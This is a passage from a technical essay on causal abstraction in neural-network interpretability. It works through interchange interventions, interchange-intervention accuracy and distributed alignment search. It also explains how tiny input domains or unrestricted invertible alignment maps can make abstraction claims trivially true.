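# When Causal Abstraction Becomes Trivial: Too Few Inputs and Too Flexible Maps

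## What a causal abstraction claim says and how it is tested

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, epidemics and human brains. It also underlies much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out which algorithms neural networks carry out internally. Anyone who has a network's weights can get the detailed causal facts about it, because they can compute every activation (the number that each artificial neuron produces) and change any of them. But researchers lack a description short enough to understand, with some assurance that it is true of the network and not merely plausible.

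A causal abstraction claim says that a low-level system, the detailed system under study, carries out the computation that a high-level model describes. The high-level model is a simpler causal model or algorithm.

Matching outputs are not enough to establish this, because different algorithms can compute the same function. A standard example is the hierarchical equality task, a version of which the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983 as a test of relational reasoning. The subject sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and "no" if only one pair matches. One algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Another compares only the first pair and works out the rest in a single step. A third copies the first object and does all the remaining work in the final step. All three give the right answer on every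 input, but they differ in what would happen if someone changed an intermediate result. Tests of causal abstraction use this difference to tell them apart.

### Causal models and the central condition

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from those of other variables. Input variables do not depend on other variables, so whoever runs the model sets their values, and the mechanisms then compute the remaining values in order.

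The three-comparison algorithm can be written as a causal model with seven variables. The inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4 are each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise, and B2 is defined the same way for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and overrides its mechanism. Setting B1 to 0 on the same input changes C to 1, even though A1 and A2 are still equal. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the inputs and activations, and its mechanisms are given by the weights and activation functions, so interventions make sense at both levels.

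To connect the levels, the analyst assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. The groups may not overlap, and the analyst may leave some low-level variables out altogether. Each group then needs a value map, a function that reads off the value of the high-level variable from the values in its group. Taken together, the value maps translate a complete state of the low-level system into a complete state of the high-level model. Call this translation τ. They also translate an intervention on whole groups into an intervention on the corresponding high-level variables. Call that translation ω. The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the low-level system L if, for every intervention *i* in a specified set,

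$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here L with subscript *i* is the low-level system with the intervention applied, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. On the left-hand side, the analyst intervenes on the low-level system, runs it, and translates the result. On the right-hand side, the analyst translates the intervention first and then performs it on the high-level model. The two results must be the same. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary behaviour as well as behaviour under interference. The input domain is the set of inputs over which the analyst states and tests the claim.

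The condition is older than its use on language models. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, trace it to Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, who defined an "exact transformation" between causal models in 2017. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern added restrictions in 2019 and arrived at constructive abstraction. The idea of clustering small variables into large ones goes back at least to Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. In a series of papers from 2020 to 2025, Atticus Geiger and co-authors turned the definition into an experimental method for neural networks.

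### A worked example

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output *y*. Each layer multiplies the values it receives, written as a row, by a matrix of weights. It then applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Call the inputs x₁ to x₄, the units of the first hidden layer h₁ to h₄, and those of the second k₁ to k₄. Written out unit by unit, the first matrix, W₁, gives

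$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4) \qquad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

The second, W₂, gives

$$k_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \qquad k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2)$$

$$k_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2) \qquad k_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4)$$

and the third, W₃, gives the output:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(k_1 + k_2 - 0.99\,k_3 - 0.99\,k_4)$$

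(The published matrix W₃ lacks the minus signs in front of 0.99. The example needs them, and they appear in the formula for a larger version of the network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give in *Causal Abstraction*. Without them, two mismatched pairs would produce *y* = 1.98 and the wrong answer.)

The first layer computes the difference within each pair, once in each direction. If the first two inputs are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0; if they differ, one of the two is 1. The units h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. The rest of the network adds up the difference within each pair, giving two numbers *a* and *b*, and outputs

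$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99\,(a+b)\big)$$

which is above zero when exactly one of the pairs differs.

The proposed alignment matches A1 to A4 with the four inputs, B1 with the pair h₁ and h₂, B2 with the pair h₃ and h₄, and C with *y*. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the high-level model. The value map for B1 returns 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and the map for B2 does the same with h₃ and h₄. The value map for C returns 1 if *y* is zero or less.

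The first input is (1, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying it by W₁ gives (0, 0, 1, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying that by W₂ gives (−1, 1, 0, 1), which ReLU turns into (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The output is above zero, so C is 0, which is correct for one matching and one mismatched pair. A second input, (0, 1, 1, 1), has the two kinds of pair in the opposite order and also produces 0.01.

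So far this shows only that the network answers correctly. To test the claim about B1, the analyst can use an interchange intervention. This means running the system on one input, the base, while setting some variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. With (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source, the analyst overwrites h₁ and h₂ with their source values, 0 and 1. The first hidden layer becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying by W₂ gives (0, 0, 1, 1), the sum at the output is −1.98, and ReLU makes it 0, so C is 1. In the high-level model, the same operation sets B1 to 0 while B2 stays at 0, and C is also 1.

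| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | *y* | C read from the network | B1, B2, C in the high-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base with h₁, h₂ from source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The third row is informative because neither input produces the answer 1 by itself, but the high-level model correctly predicts that combining the two runs in this way will. For this network, the model's predictions are correct for every choice of base and source among the sixteen possible inputs.

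The match has two limits. The first concerns the values that an intervention may use. Suppose the second pair matches and someone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 5, a combination that no input produces. The two units are equal, so the value map gives B1 = 1 and the high-level model gives C = 1. But the network outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which maps to C = 0. Value maps may therefore be partial, meaning that the analyst leaves them undefined for values that no input produces, and the claim does not cover those values. The second limit concerns the inputs. If they could be any numbers, the network would go wrong whenever the difference within one mismatched pair was more than 199 times the difference within the other. On (200, 0, 1, 0), for instance, both pairs are mismatched, so C should be 1, but *y* is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which maps to C = 0. The claim "this network implements the three-comparison algorithm"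 is therefore true on the sixteen binary inputs but false on the wider domain.

### Scoring a partial match

Few trained networks satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers usually report a score. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested interchange interventions on which the system gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{interchange interventions with the predicted output}}{\text{interchange interventions tested}}$$

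In the small network there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose a base and a source for an intervention on B1. The alignment above gets all 256 right, so its IIA is 1. Suppose the analyst had instead matched B1 to h₁ alone. In the example from the table, h₁ is 0 on both inputs, so copying it across leaves the output at 0.01 and the prediction fails. Over all 256 combinations this alignment succeeds 176 times, for an IIA of about 0.69, while guessing a yes-or-no answer would score about 0.5. No value map could recover B1 from h₁, because h₁ is 0 both when the first pair matches and when it is (0, 1).

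The number of combinations grows quickly. With three possible shapes in each position instead of two values, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 choices of a base and one source, and 531,441 choices of a base and two sources, which are needed to change B1 and B2 at once. An exhaustive check is infeasible for a language model, so researchers test a sample.

IIA also compares only the outputs after an intervention, whereas the definition's central condition requires every high-level variable to have the right value. Analysts usually stipulate the value maps for the intermediate variables by assigning the activations that an input produces to the values that the high-level model takes on that input. This fails if two inputs produce the same activations but need different high-level values, as happens with h₁ above.

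### Alignment maps and distributed abstraction

The network in the example was designed by hand, with separate units for each high-level variable. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. A single neuron often helps represent several things at once, and then no grouping of neurons will satisfy the condition, even if the network computes the right intermediate results.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

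$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, V1 and V2, which hold the first and second inputs. If we match V1 to h₁ and V2 to h₂, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying V1 from the source should give "true". But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

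The hidden layer does hold both inputs, but in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating the layer back by 20 degrees yields two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. If the analyst copies the first of these coordinates from the source and then undoes the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. They sum to 1.88, and the output is "true" as predicted. The first test failed because of the coordinates the analyst used to describe the layer.

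An alignment map generalises this rotation. It is an invertible function, usually written φ, that re-describes a layer's activations in new coordinates, so that the analyst can match high-level variables to groups of coordinates rather than only to groups of neurons. Because the function is invertible, the analyst can always recover the original activations. The high-level model is a distributed abstraction of the system if it is a constructive abstraction after such a map is applied. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the same idea abstraction-under-translation, and they hold that a system implements a computation only if it meets this condition.

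An interchange intervention in the new coordinates has three steps. The analyst applies φ to the layer's activations on the base and on the source, replaces the coordinates assigned to the chosen variable with their source values, and applies the inverse of φ to get activations that the rest of the network can process. In symbols,

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(P_{\text{rest}}\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + P_X\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

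where P with the subscript X keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable X, and the other P keeps all the rest.

### Distributed alignment search

The right rotation is obvious from the weights in the "and" network, but researchers have to search for it in a large network. They usually use distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. DAS learns the alignment map by gradient descent, the procedure of repeated small adjustments that is also used to train neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as follows.

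1. The analyst picks a layer and fixes the partition, that is, how many of the new coordinates belong to each high-level variable and how many belong to none.
2. The analyst samples a base input, one or more high-level variables to change, and a source input for each of them.
3. Running the high-level model on the base, with the chosen variables set to their source values, gives the predicted output.
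4. The network runs on the same base with the matching interchange intervention, carried out through the current version of φ. The loss is large if the network assigns low probability to the predicted output.
5. Gradient descent adjusts φ to reduce the loss. The network and the high-level model stay frozen throughout.

After many rounds, the analyst measures IIA with the finished map. Sutter and colleagues measure it on combinations of inputs not used in training.

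The original experiments included a three-layer network that had learned the hierarchical equality task. With a rotation as the alignment map, the three-comparison algorithm reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60 there. The rival algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed close to 0.5 even with the best rotation, so fitting a rotation did not guarantee a high score. These figures come from the data used to fit the rotations. They suggest that the network computes the two equalities as intermediate steps, in coordinates that each combine several neurons.

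During training, DAS adjusts the map until interventions produce the outputs that the high-level model predicts. It doesn't separately check whether the coordinates it finds already held the variable. A good score is evidence that they did only if the search could not have succeeded otherwise, which depends on how much freedom the search had.

### What the analyst chooses, and what "trivial" means

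Convention fixes the value maps for the inputs and outputs, since the analyst already knows how to read them, but the analyst is free to choose almost everything else. The analyst decides which inputs make up the domain and how to sample from it. The main choices about interventions are whether to allow any value or only values that some input produces, and whether to change variables one at a time or together. The maps can range from leaving the neurons as they are, through rotations, to any invertible function. The analyst also makes smaller decisions, such as which layer to use and how many coordinates to give each variable, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns the number of coordinates during training.

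A causal abstraction claim says that *there is* an admissible map under which the system and the high-level model agree for *every* intervention in the set. Removing inputs or interventions leaves fewer cases in which they have to agree, and admitting more maps gives more chances of finding one that works. Either change makes the claim easier to satisfy whether or not the system computes anything like the high-level model, so a successful result is weaker evidence that it does.

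A criterion for causal abstraction is trivial if, for nearly every system and nearly every high-level model, some admissible map makes the model count as an abstraction of the system. The map may differ for each pair of system and model, and may be built with full knowledge of both. Each abstraction claim is then still true, but we learn almost nothing about the system from it, because a claim of the same kind would have been true of almost any other algorithm. "Nearly" allows for modest conditions, such as that the system gives the right outputs and is large enough for the model to fit. Under conditions of this sort, Sutter and colleagues prove that the criterion is trivial when interventions use only values that inputs can produce and the alignment map may be any invertible function.

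## Choosing the inputs: why one or two are not enough

A causal abstraction claim can become trivial even with a simple map if the input domain is very small. An analyst can then match a network to almost any algorithm without transforming the neurons. Shrinking the domain removes both ordinary runs and interventions, because interchange interventions take their values from inputs in the domain.

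### One input

Suppose the domain contains a single input. The base and the source of every interchange intervention are then the same. If *h* stands for a layer's activations on that input, the formula for an interchange intervention becomes

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(P_{\text{rest}}\,\phi(h) + P_X\,\phi(h)\big) = \phi^{-1}(\phi(h)) = h$$

Together, the two projections keep every coordinate, so their outputs add up to φ(*h*), and the inverse map returns the original activations. The intervention therefore replaces a value with itself for every alignment map φ, even when the analyst changes several variables at once. The intervention in the high-level model also replaces a value with itself.

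The analyst can also choose the value maps for the intermediate variables, and no conflict can arise because a single input gives each variable only one value. The only remaining requirement is that the outputs agree, so any high-level model with the right output passes, provided the network has enough variables to match the model's. Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that ordinary objects implement any automaton also uses a single run.

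For the input (1, 1, 1, 0) to the small hand-designed network, the correct answer is C = 0. The three-comparison algorithm gives this answer, but so do a model that copies A4 into a variable P and then copies P into C, and a model that computes some variable Q but always outputs 0. If the analyst matches B1, P or Q to the units h₁ and h₂, which are both 0 on this input, each model gets an IIA of 1.

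The result changes if the analyst may set any value. Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 and 1, which this input never produces, makes the network output C = 1. The three-comparison algorithm predicts this if the analyst counts the new values as B1 = 0. The model that always outputs 0 now fails, provided the analyst counts the new values as a change in Q. But the copying model still passes if the new values count as P = 1, even though h₁ and h₂ carry no information about A4. With the input held fixed, interventions on an intermediate variable can show how the output depends on that variable, but not how the variable depends on the inputs.

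The formal definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* brings in some of these wider interventions, because it requires every value of a high-level variable to correspond to at least one low-level value. With only one input, the analyst can meet this requirement by restricting each high-level variable to a single value, but then the test is empty again. The analyst can instead assign high-level values to activations that the input does not produce. This makes the test harder to pass, but sometimes for the wrong reason, as when the three-comparison algorithm itself failed with h₁ and h₂ both set to 5. Adding inputs is usually better, because the new values then come from states that the network actually reaches.

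### How much a few inputs leave open

With *n* inputs there are *n*² ways to choose a base and a source, and *n* of them pair an input with itself. With two inputs, half of the interchange interventions on a given variable therefore change nothing. Other interventions test little because the base and the source differ but have the same value for that variable. Of the 256 interventions on B1 in the small network, 96 leave h₁ and h₂ unchanged, another 32 change those units without changing B1, and only 128 change B1. Interventions that leave the variable unchanged can account for much of a respectable IIA.

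A count of input-output functions gives a sense of how little a few cases settle. A yes-or-no question about *m* binary inputs has 2^*m* possible cases, and a function may answer each case either way, so there are

$$2^{2^m}$$

functions in all. Testing *n* different cases fixes *n* of the answers and leaves

$$2^{2^m-n}$$

functions that agree with everything observed. For the four binary inputs of the equality task, the numbers are as follows.

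| Cases tested | Functions still possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 |
| 1 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 256 |
| 15 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 |

Twenty binary inputs give more than a million cases, and a thousand tests still leave 2 to the power of 1,047,576 possible functions. Sutter and colleagues point out that a language model's inputs are finite strings of text, of which there are infinitely many. No finite number of tests can narrow the possible functions on those inputs to a finite number.

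The count is only a rough measure of the problem. It is too low in one respect, because it leaves out the many different algorithms that compute each function. But most of the functions it includes are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would propose. Someone with good reason to expect a simple algorithm can rule out nearly all of them, though that reason has to come from outside the tests.

Interventions rule out more high-level models than outputs alone do. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 high-level models in which B1 is some function of the first pair, B2 is some function of the second pair, and C is some function of B1 and B2. We can test them against the small network on the two inputs used earlier, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1). The ordinary runs both give C = 0, and swapping B1 in either direction gives C = 1. These four results determine how C depends on B1 and B2, and only 64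 models fit them, or 16 if we ignore differences that only exchange the labels 0 and 1.

But the surviving models define B1 differently. It could be "A1 equals A2", "A1 is 1", "A1 and A2 are both 1", or "A1 is 1 or A2 is 0". All four readings give 1 for the pair (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 1), the only pairs the analyst has tried. Adding the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) would cover all four combinations for each pair, and interchange interventions among the four inputs would then leave a single model, apart from the labelling. A few well-chosen inputs can therefore be enough if the analyst is entitled to assume the general shape of the model. Without that assumption and without interventions, the same four inputs leave 4,096 possible functions.

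### A model that credits the wrong input

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a case in which a wrong model passes every test on two inputs. The low-level system M has five variables, each 0 or 1. The values worked out in the post fit these mechanisms:

$$X_3 = X_1 \qquad X_4 = X_2 \qquad X_5 = X_3$$

The output X5 depends on X1 through X3, while X2 affects only X4, which affects nothing else. The high-level model M\* is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The analyst correctly matches Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, but wrongly matches Y1 to X2. The natural interpretation of the result is that X2 causes the output.

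The domain contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Besides changing the inputs, the only permitted interventions are setting Y2 to 0 or setting it to 1. The analyst carries out each one by setting X3 to the same value.

| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | X2, X3, X5 in M | Y1, Y2, Y3 in M\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none, or X3 set to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | X3 set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
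| (1, 1) | none, or X3 set to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | X3 set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), outside the domain | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

M\* passes every test within the domain but fails on (1, 0), where it predicts 0 and the system outputs 1. Testing more values of X3 would not have helped, because the analyst has already set it to both of its possible values. The error lies upstream of X3, so only changing the inputs could expose it. The post argues that Geiger and colleagues' general definition of abstraction in *Causal Abstraction* has the same problem.

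Such definitions usually let the analyst set each input variable separately. Setting X2 to 1 while X1 stays at 0 would expose the mistake, but it would also produce the input (0, 1), which the domain excludes. The post suggests that anyone troubled by this can treat X1 and X2 as a single variable with two possible values. On this domain, "read off X1" and "read off X2" are the same function, since they return the same value on both inputs. The formal condition therefore does not distinguish them, and the only difference is the name the analyst gives to Y1.

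Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each *o* is a true-or-false comparison between symbols in the prompt. They used DAS to look for the final answer and found a candidate location in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into two groups within which interchange interventions succeeded. In one group "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was simply o₃, and a feature that carried only o₃ could be mistaken for the answer. In the other group "o₁ and o₂" was true, so the answer was always "true" and swaps should have changed nothing. The hypothesis did well on swaps within each group but badly on swaps between them. An analyst who had sampled only from the first group could reasonably have reported that the network stored its final answer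 in layer 7.

### Valid on *n* inputs, wrong on the next

A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that the difficulty is quite general: for any abstraction that holds on a finite domain, there is another low-level system on which it holds just as well until someone adds one more input. The post's author restated the construction in a simpler form. Number the inputs, and suppose that M\* is a valid abstraction of M on inputs 1 to *n*. Define a new system M⁺ by

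$$M^{+}(j) = \begin{cases} M(j) & \text{if } j \le n \\ c & \text{if } j > n \end{cases}$$

where *c* is any output that does not translate into what M\* predicts for input *n* + 1. The only requirement is that such an output exists. On the first *n* inputs nothing distinguishes M⁺ from M, and on the next one M\* is wrong.

The small equality network can be made to fail on a single input by adding one unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3) and passes its value directly to the sum at the output. On (1, 1, 1, 1) the unit is 1, so *y* becomes 1 and the network wrongly answers C = 0. The unit is 0 on the other fifteen inputs. An analyst who tested only those fifteen would find that all 225 interchange interventions on B1 succeed.

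The post's author found this unsurprising and concluded that researchers need to work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. That seems right, since the argument applies to any finite set of tests. The assumptions can sometimes be checked. Someone with the weights of the small network could look for an extra unit or run the sixteenth input. In a large language model, neither check can be complete. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a familiar practical version of the problem, in which disabling a circuit (a part of a network said to produce some behaviour) suppresses the behaviour on the test set, but the circuit does not reliably account for the behaviour on other kinds of input.

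### Is the explanation wrong on the narrow domain?

Another commenter was willing to accept M\* if it stated the condition "X1 equals X2". The commenter argued that networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they meet, even though people can construct exceptions, so we should allow explanations of typical behaviour that state their conditions. The post's author agreed that the condition would make M\*'s predictions correct, but denied that this made M\* a good explanation of how the system works, even on those two inputs.

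Failing to generalise and misdescribing the network are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. The network with the extra unit shows a failure to generalise without misdescription. It does compare the objects in each pair on the fifteen tested inputs, and the three-comparison algorithm goes wrong only where the extra unit has an effect. If someone instead wired X1 and X2 together so that they could never differ, M\* would predict correctly on every input but would still misdescribe the network by assigning X1's role to X2.

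Stating the condition fixes the failure to generalise. Whether it also fixes the misdescription depends on what the claim means. If matching Y1 to X2 means only that X2 reliably predicts the output, the commenter is right and there is no misdescription. If it means that X2 makes a difference to the output, the claim is about what would happen if X2 changed and X1 did not. The condition excludes exactly those cases, so the tests provide no evidence for the claim, which is false in this system. Most people who call something a mechanistic explanation mean it causally, and on that reading the post's author has the stronger argument.

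The right mechanism can still sometimes be found on a narrow domain. X2 can influence the rest of the system only through X4. Copying X4 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) leaves the output at 0, while copying X3 changes it to 1. Together with the wiring, these results rule out X2 without any new input. The test did not rule out M\* because M\* has no variable for X4 and doesn't specify the route by which X2 is supposed to reach X3. A more careful claim would be that, when X1 and X2 are equal, the output equals their shared value and X3 carries it.

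### Stating the domain

A useful statement of the domain gives a rule for deciding whether a new input belongs. "The sixteen binary inputs" is such a rule, and so is "inputs on which X1 equals X2". "Our test set" is not, unless the reader can find out how the researchers built it. The statement should mention any input variables that always vary together, since the tests cannot distinguish between them. The names of the high-level variables should imply no more than the domain supports. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces but fails when arrows replace the faces. They would say that the child's internal state represents sameness at best within some limited domain.

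The analyst also needs to say which values the interventions used and how the tests were drawn. If *k* independently drawn tests all succeed, the failure rate under the same sampling method is probably below 3/*k* (with 95 per cent confidence), so a thousand successes suggest a rate below 0.3 per cent. This bound gives little information about inputs that the sampling would rarely or never produce. Reporting how many of the interventions should have changed the output also helps.

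Li and colleagues tried to isolate the part of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, that represents the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, but it rose to about 98 per cent when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer at "English", so an intervention that transferred nothing would also pass. The high score on this narrow domain is therefore not much better evidence than a score on one input.

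Their experiment with Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct gave a more informative restriction. The prompts list ten groups of items, such as a person, a container and a liquid, and then ask about one group. The hypothesis was that the model uses the position of that group in the list to find the answer. Only 24 per cent of the pairs of inputs passed in both directions. When Li and colleagues looked for a large set of inputs that worked together, they found mostly questions about the first three groups and the last. Position varies within this set, so many of the swaps should change the answer.

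They had chosen this set by looking at the results, which is risky because any single input that the network answers correctly forms a perfectly consistent set by itself, so such a search always finds something. They therefore turned the set into a rule and tested it on inputs they had not used in the search. The rule "first three groups or last" gave an IIA of 90 per cent. A classifier that used features of the model's own activations reached 98 per cent, but readers would find it much harder to tell whether a given prompt falls inside its domain. The plainer rule may therefore be the better choice for a published claim. The claim would be that, on ten-group prompts of this type that the model answers correctly, when the question concerns one of the first three groups or the last, the activations at the end of the prompt in layer 15 carry the position of that group, and interventions on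 them give the predicted answer about nine times in ten.

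## Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network

A large, clearly stated input domain does not help much if the analyst may choose any invertible function as the alignment map. The map, even a very simple one, can then supply the structure that the analyst attributes to the network.

### A circuit that passes after recoding

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit, M\*, that solves the hierarchical equality task. It takes the same four binary inputs as the three-comparison algorithm. If eq(x, y) is 1 when x and y are equal and 0 otherwise, its other variables are

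$$D_1 = \mathrm{eq}(A_1, A_2) \qquad D_2 = \mathrm{eq}\big(\mathrm{eq}(A_1, A_2),\ \mathrm{eq}(A_3, A_4)\big) \qquad C = D_2$$

D2 computes the whole answer from the inputs in one step, and C copies it. D1 holds the result of the first comparison, but nothing depends on D1, so changing it alone never changes the output. D1 therefore cannot be matched to B1 as things stand. No variable holds the result of the second comparison.

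We can keep D1 and replace D2 with the new coordinate eq(D1, D2). This recoding is invertible, because applying eq with D1 again gives back D2. On every input, the new coordinate equals eq(A3, A4), which is B2. In these coordinates, M\* is the three-comparison algorithm.

In the worked example, the base (1, 1, 1, 0) gives D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, so its new coordinates are (1, 0). The source (0, 1, 1, 1) gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, so its new coordinates are (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (0, 0). Converting back gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, so C is 1, as the algorithm predicts. But C changed only because the inverse map changed D2. The operation overwrites the finished answer, although the analyst describes it as an intervention on the first comparison.

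The same thing happens when we fix B1 at 1 for all inputs. In M\*, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also replace D2's mechanism with one that compares only A3 and A4. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that M\* does not really implement the algorithm, but they keep a definition of implementation under which it does.

M\* does at least compute the first comparison somewhere. Sutter and colleagues prove that a flexible enough map doesn't need even that.

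### The theorem and its assumptions

By their Theorem 1, if a high-level model and a neural network together meet the five conditions below, there is an invertible map for each layer under which the high-level model is a distributed abstraction of the network. The match is exact for all interventions whose values come from running the network on some input, with or without earlier interventions of the same kind. The maps must leave the inputs unchanged, and the output is always the network's top-ranked answer.

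1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network rank that answer strictly first.
4. The network has enough neurons in the right order. Each high-level variable can have a neuron to itself, a variable that depends on another can sit in a later layer, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
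5. The network solves the task, giving the same answer as the high-level model on every input.

None of these conditions concerns how the network gets its answers.

### The proof on four inputs

The construction is easiest to follow on a domain of four inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where *a* is the first bit and *b* is the second. The task is to compute *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. In the high-level model, an inner variable V copies *a*, and the output is V XOR *b*.

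Suppose the network has a hidden layer with two units, *u* and *t*. *u* already holds the answer, and the network outputs 1 if *u* is above 0.5. *t* holds an arbitrary tag that has no effect on the output.

| Input | *u* | *t* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

After this layer, the network does not use *a* as a separate quantity, but we can still build a map under which V passes every test.

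We first give each natural state (a state that an input produces) two new coordinates, either of which identifies the state by itself. We number the inputs 1 to 4 in the order of the table and give the state from input *k* the coordinates (*k*, *k*). The first coordinate belongs to V and the second is spare. To read off V, the value map only has to return 0 if the first coordinate is 1 or 2, and 1 if it is 3 or 4.

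An interchange intervention with source *j* and base *k* takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, giving (*j*, *k*). If *j* and *k* are the same, this is a natural state. Otherwise, no input produces this combination, and nothing yet determines which activations it stands for. But the two coordinates identify the source and the base, so we can run the high-level model to find the required output, which is the source's *a* XOR the base's *b*.

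| Source for V | Base 00 | Base 01 | Base 10 | Base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The four bold entries are natural states, where the network's own behaviour fixes the output. The other twelve are recombinations. We map each recombination to its own activation vector, chosen so that the network gives the required output. We can do this by setting *u* to the required output and *t* to an unused number such as 4*j* + *k*. For example, with 10 as the source and 01 as the base, the new coordinates are (3, 2). The high-level model predicts 1 XOR 1 = 0, so we map (3, 2) to *u* = 0 and *t* = 14. The network then outputs 0, as predicted.

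The map must also be defined on the rest of the plane. The sixteen activation vectors are paired with sixteen coordinate vectors, and no point appears in both lists. The map can therefore swap the two members of each pair and leave every other point fixed. The resulting map is invertible on the whole plane and has an IIA of 1.

A shorter construction works for this choice of V. If the new coordinates are *a* and *b*, copying *a* from a source gives the natural state of some other input, for which the network already gives the correct output. The longer table matters because it also works for models without this shortcut. Suppose V still copies *a*, but the output is 1 whenever V and *a* disagree. This model is right on every ordinary run but makes bizarre predictions about interventions. To fit it, we change the required output to 1 in the eight cells where the source and the base have different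 values of *a*, and use the base's own output in the other four recombinations.

In fact, we can fill the twelve cells however we like. There are 2¹² = 4,096 high-level models in which V records the entire input and the output is a function of V and the input that is correct whenever the two agree, one model for each way of filling the cells. Each predicts a different set of results for the twelve swaps, yet the network matches every model perfectly. This is because whoever built the map ran the high-level model and copied its answers into the map.

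### From four inputs to any network

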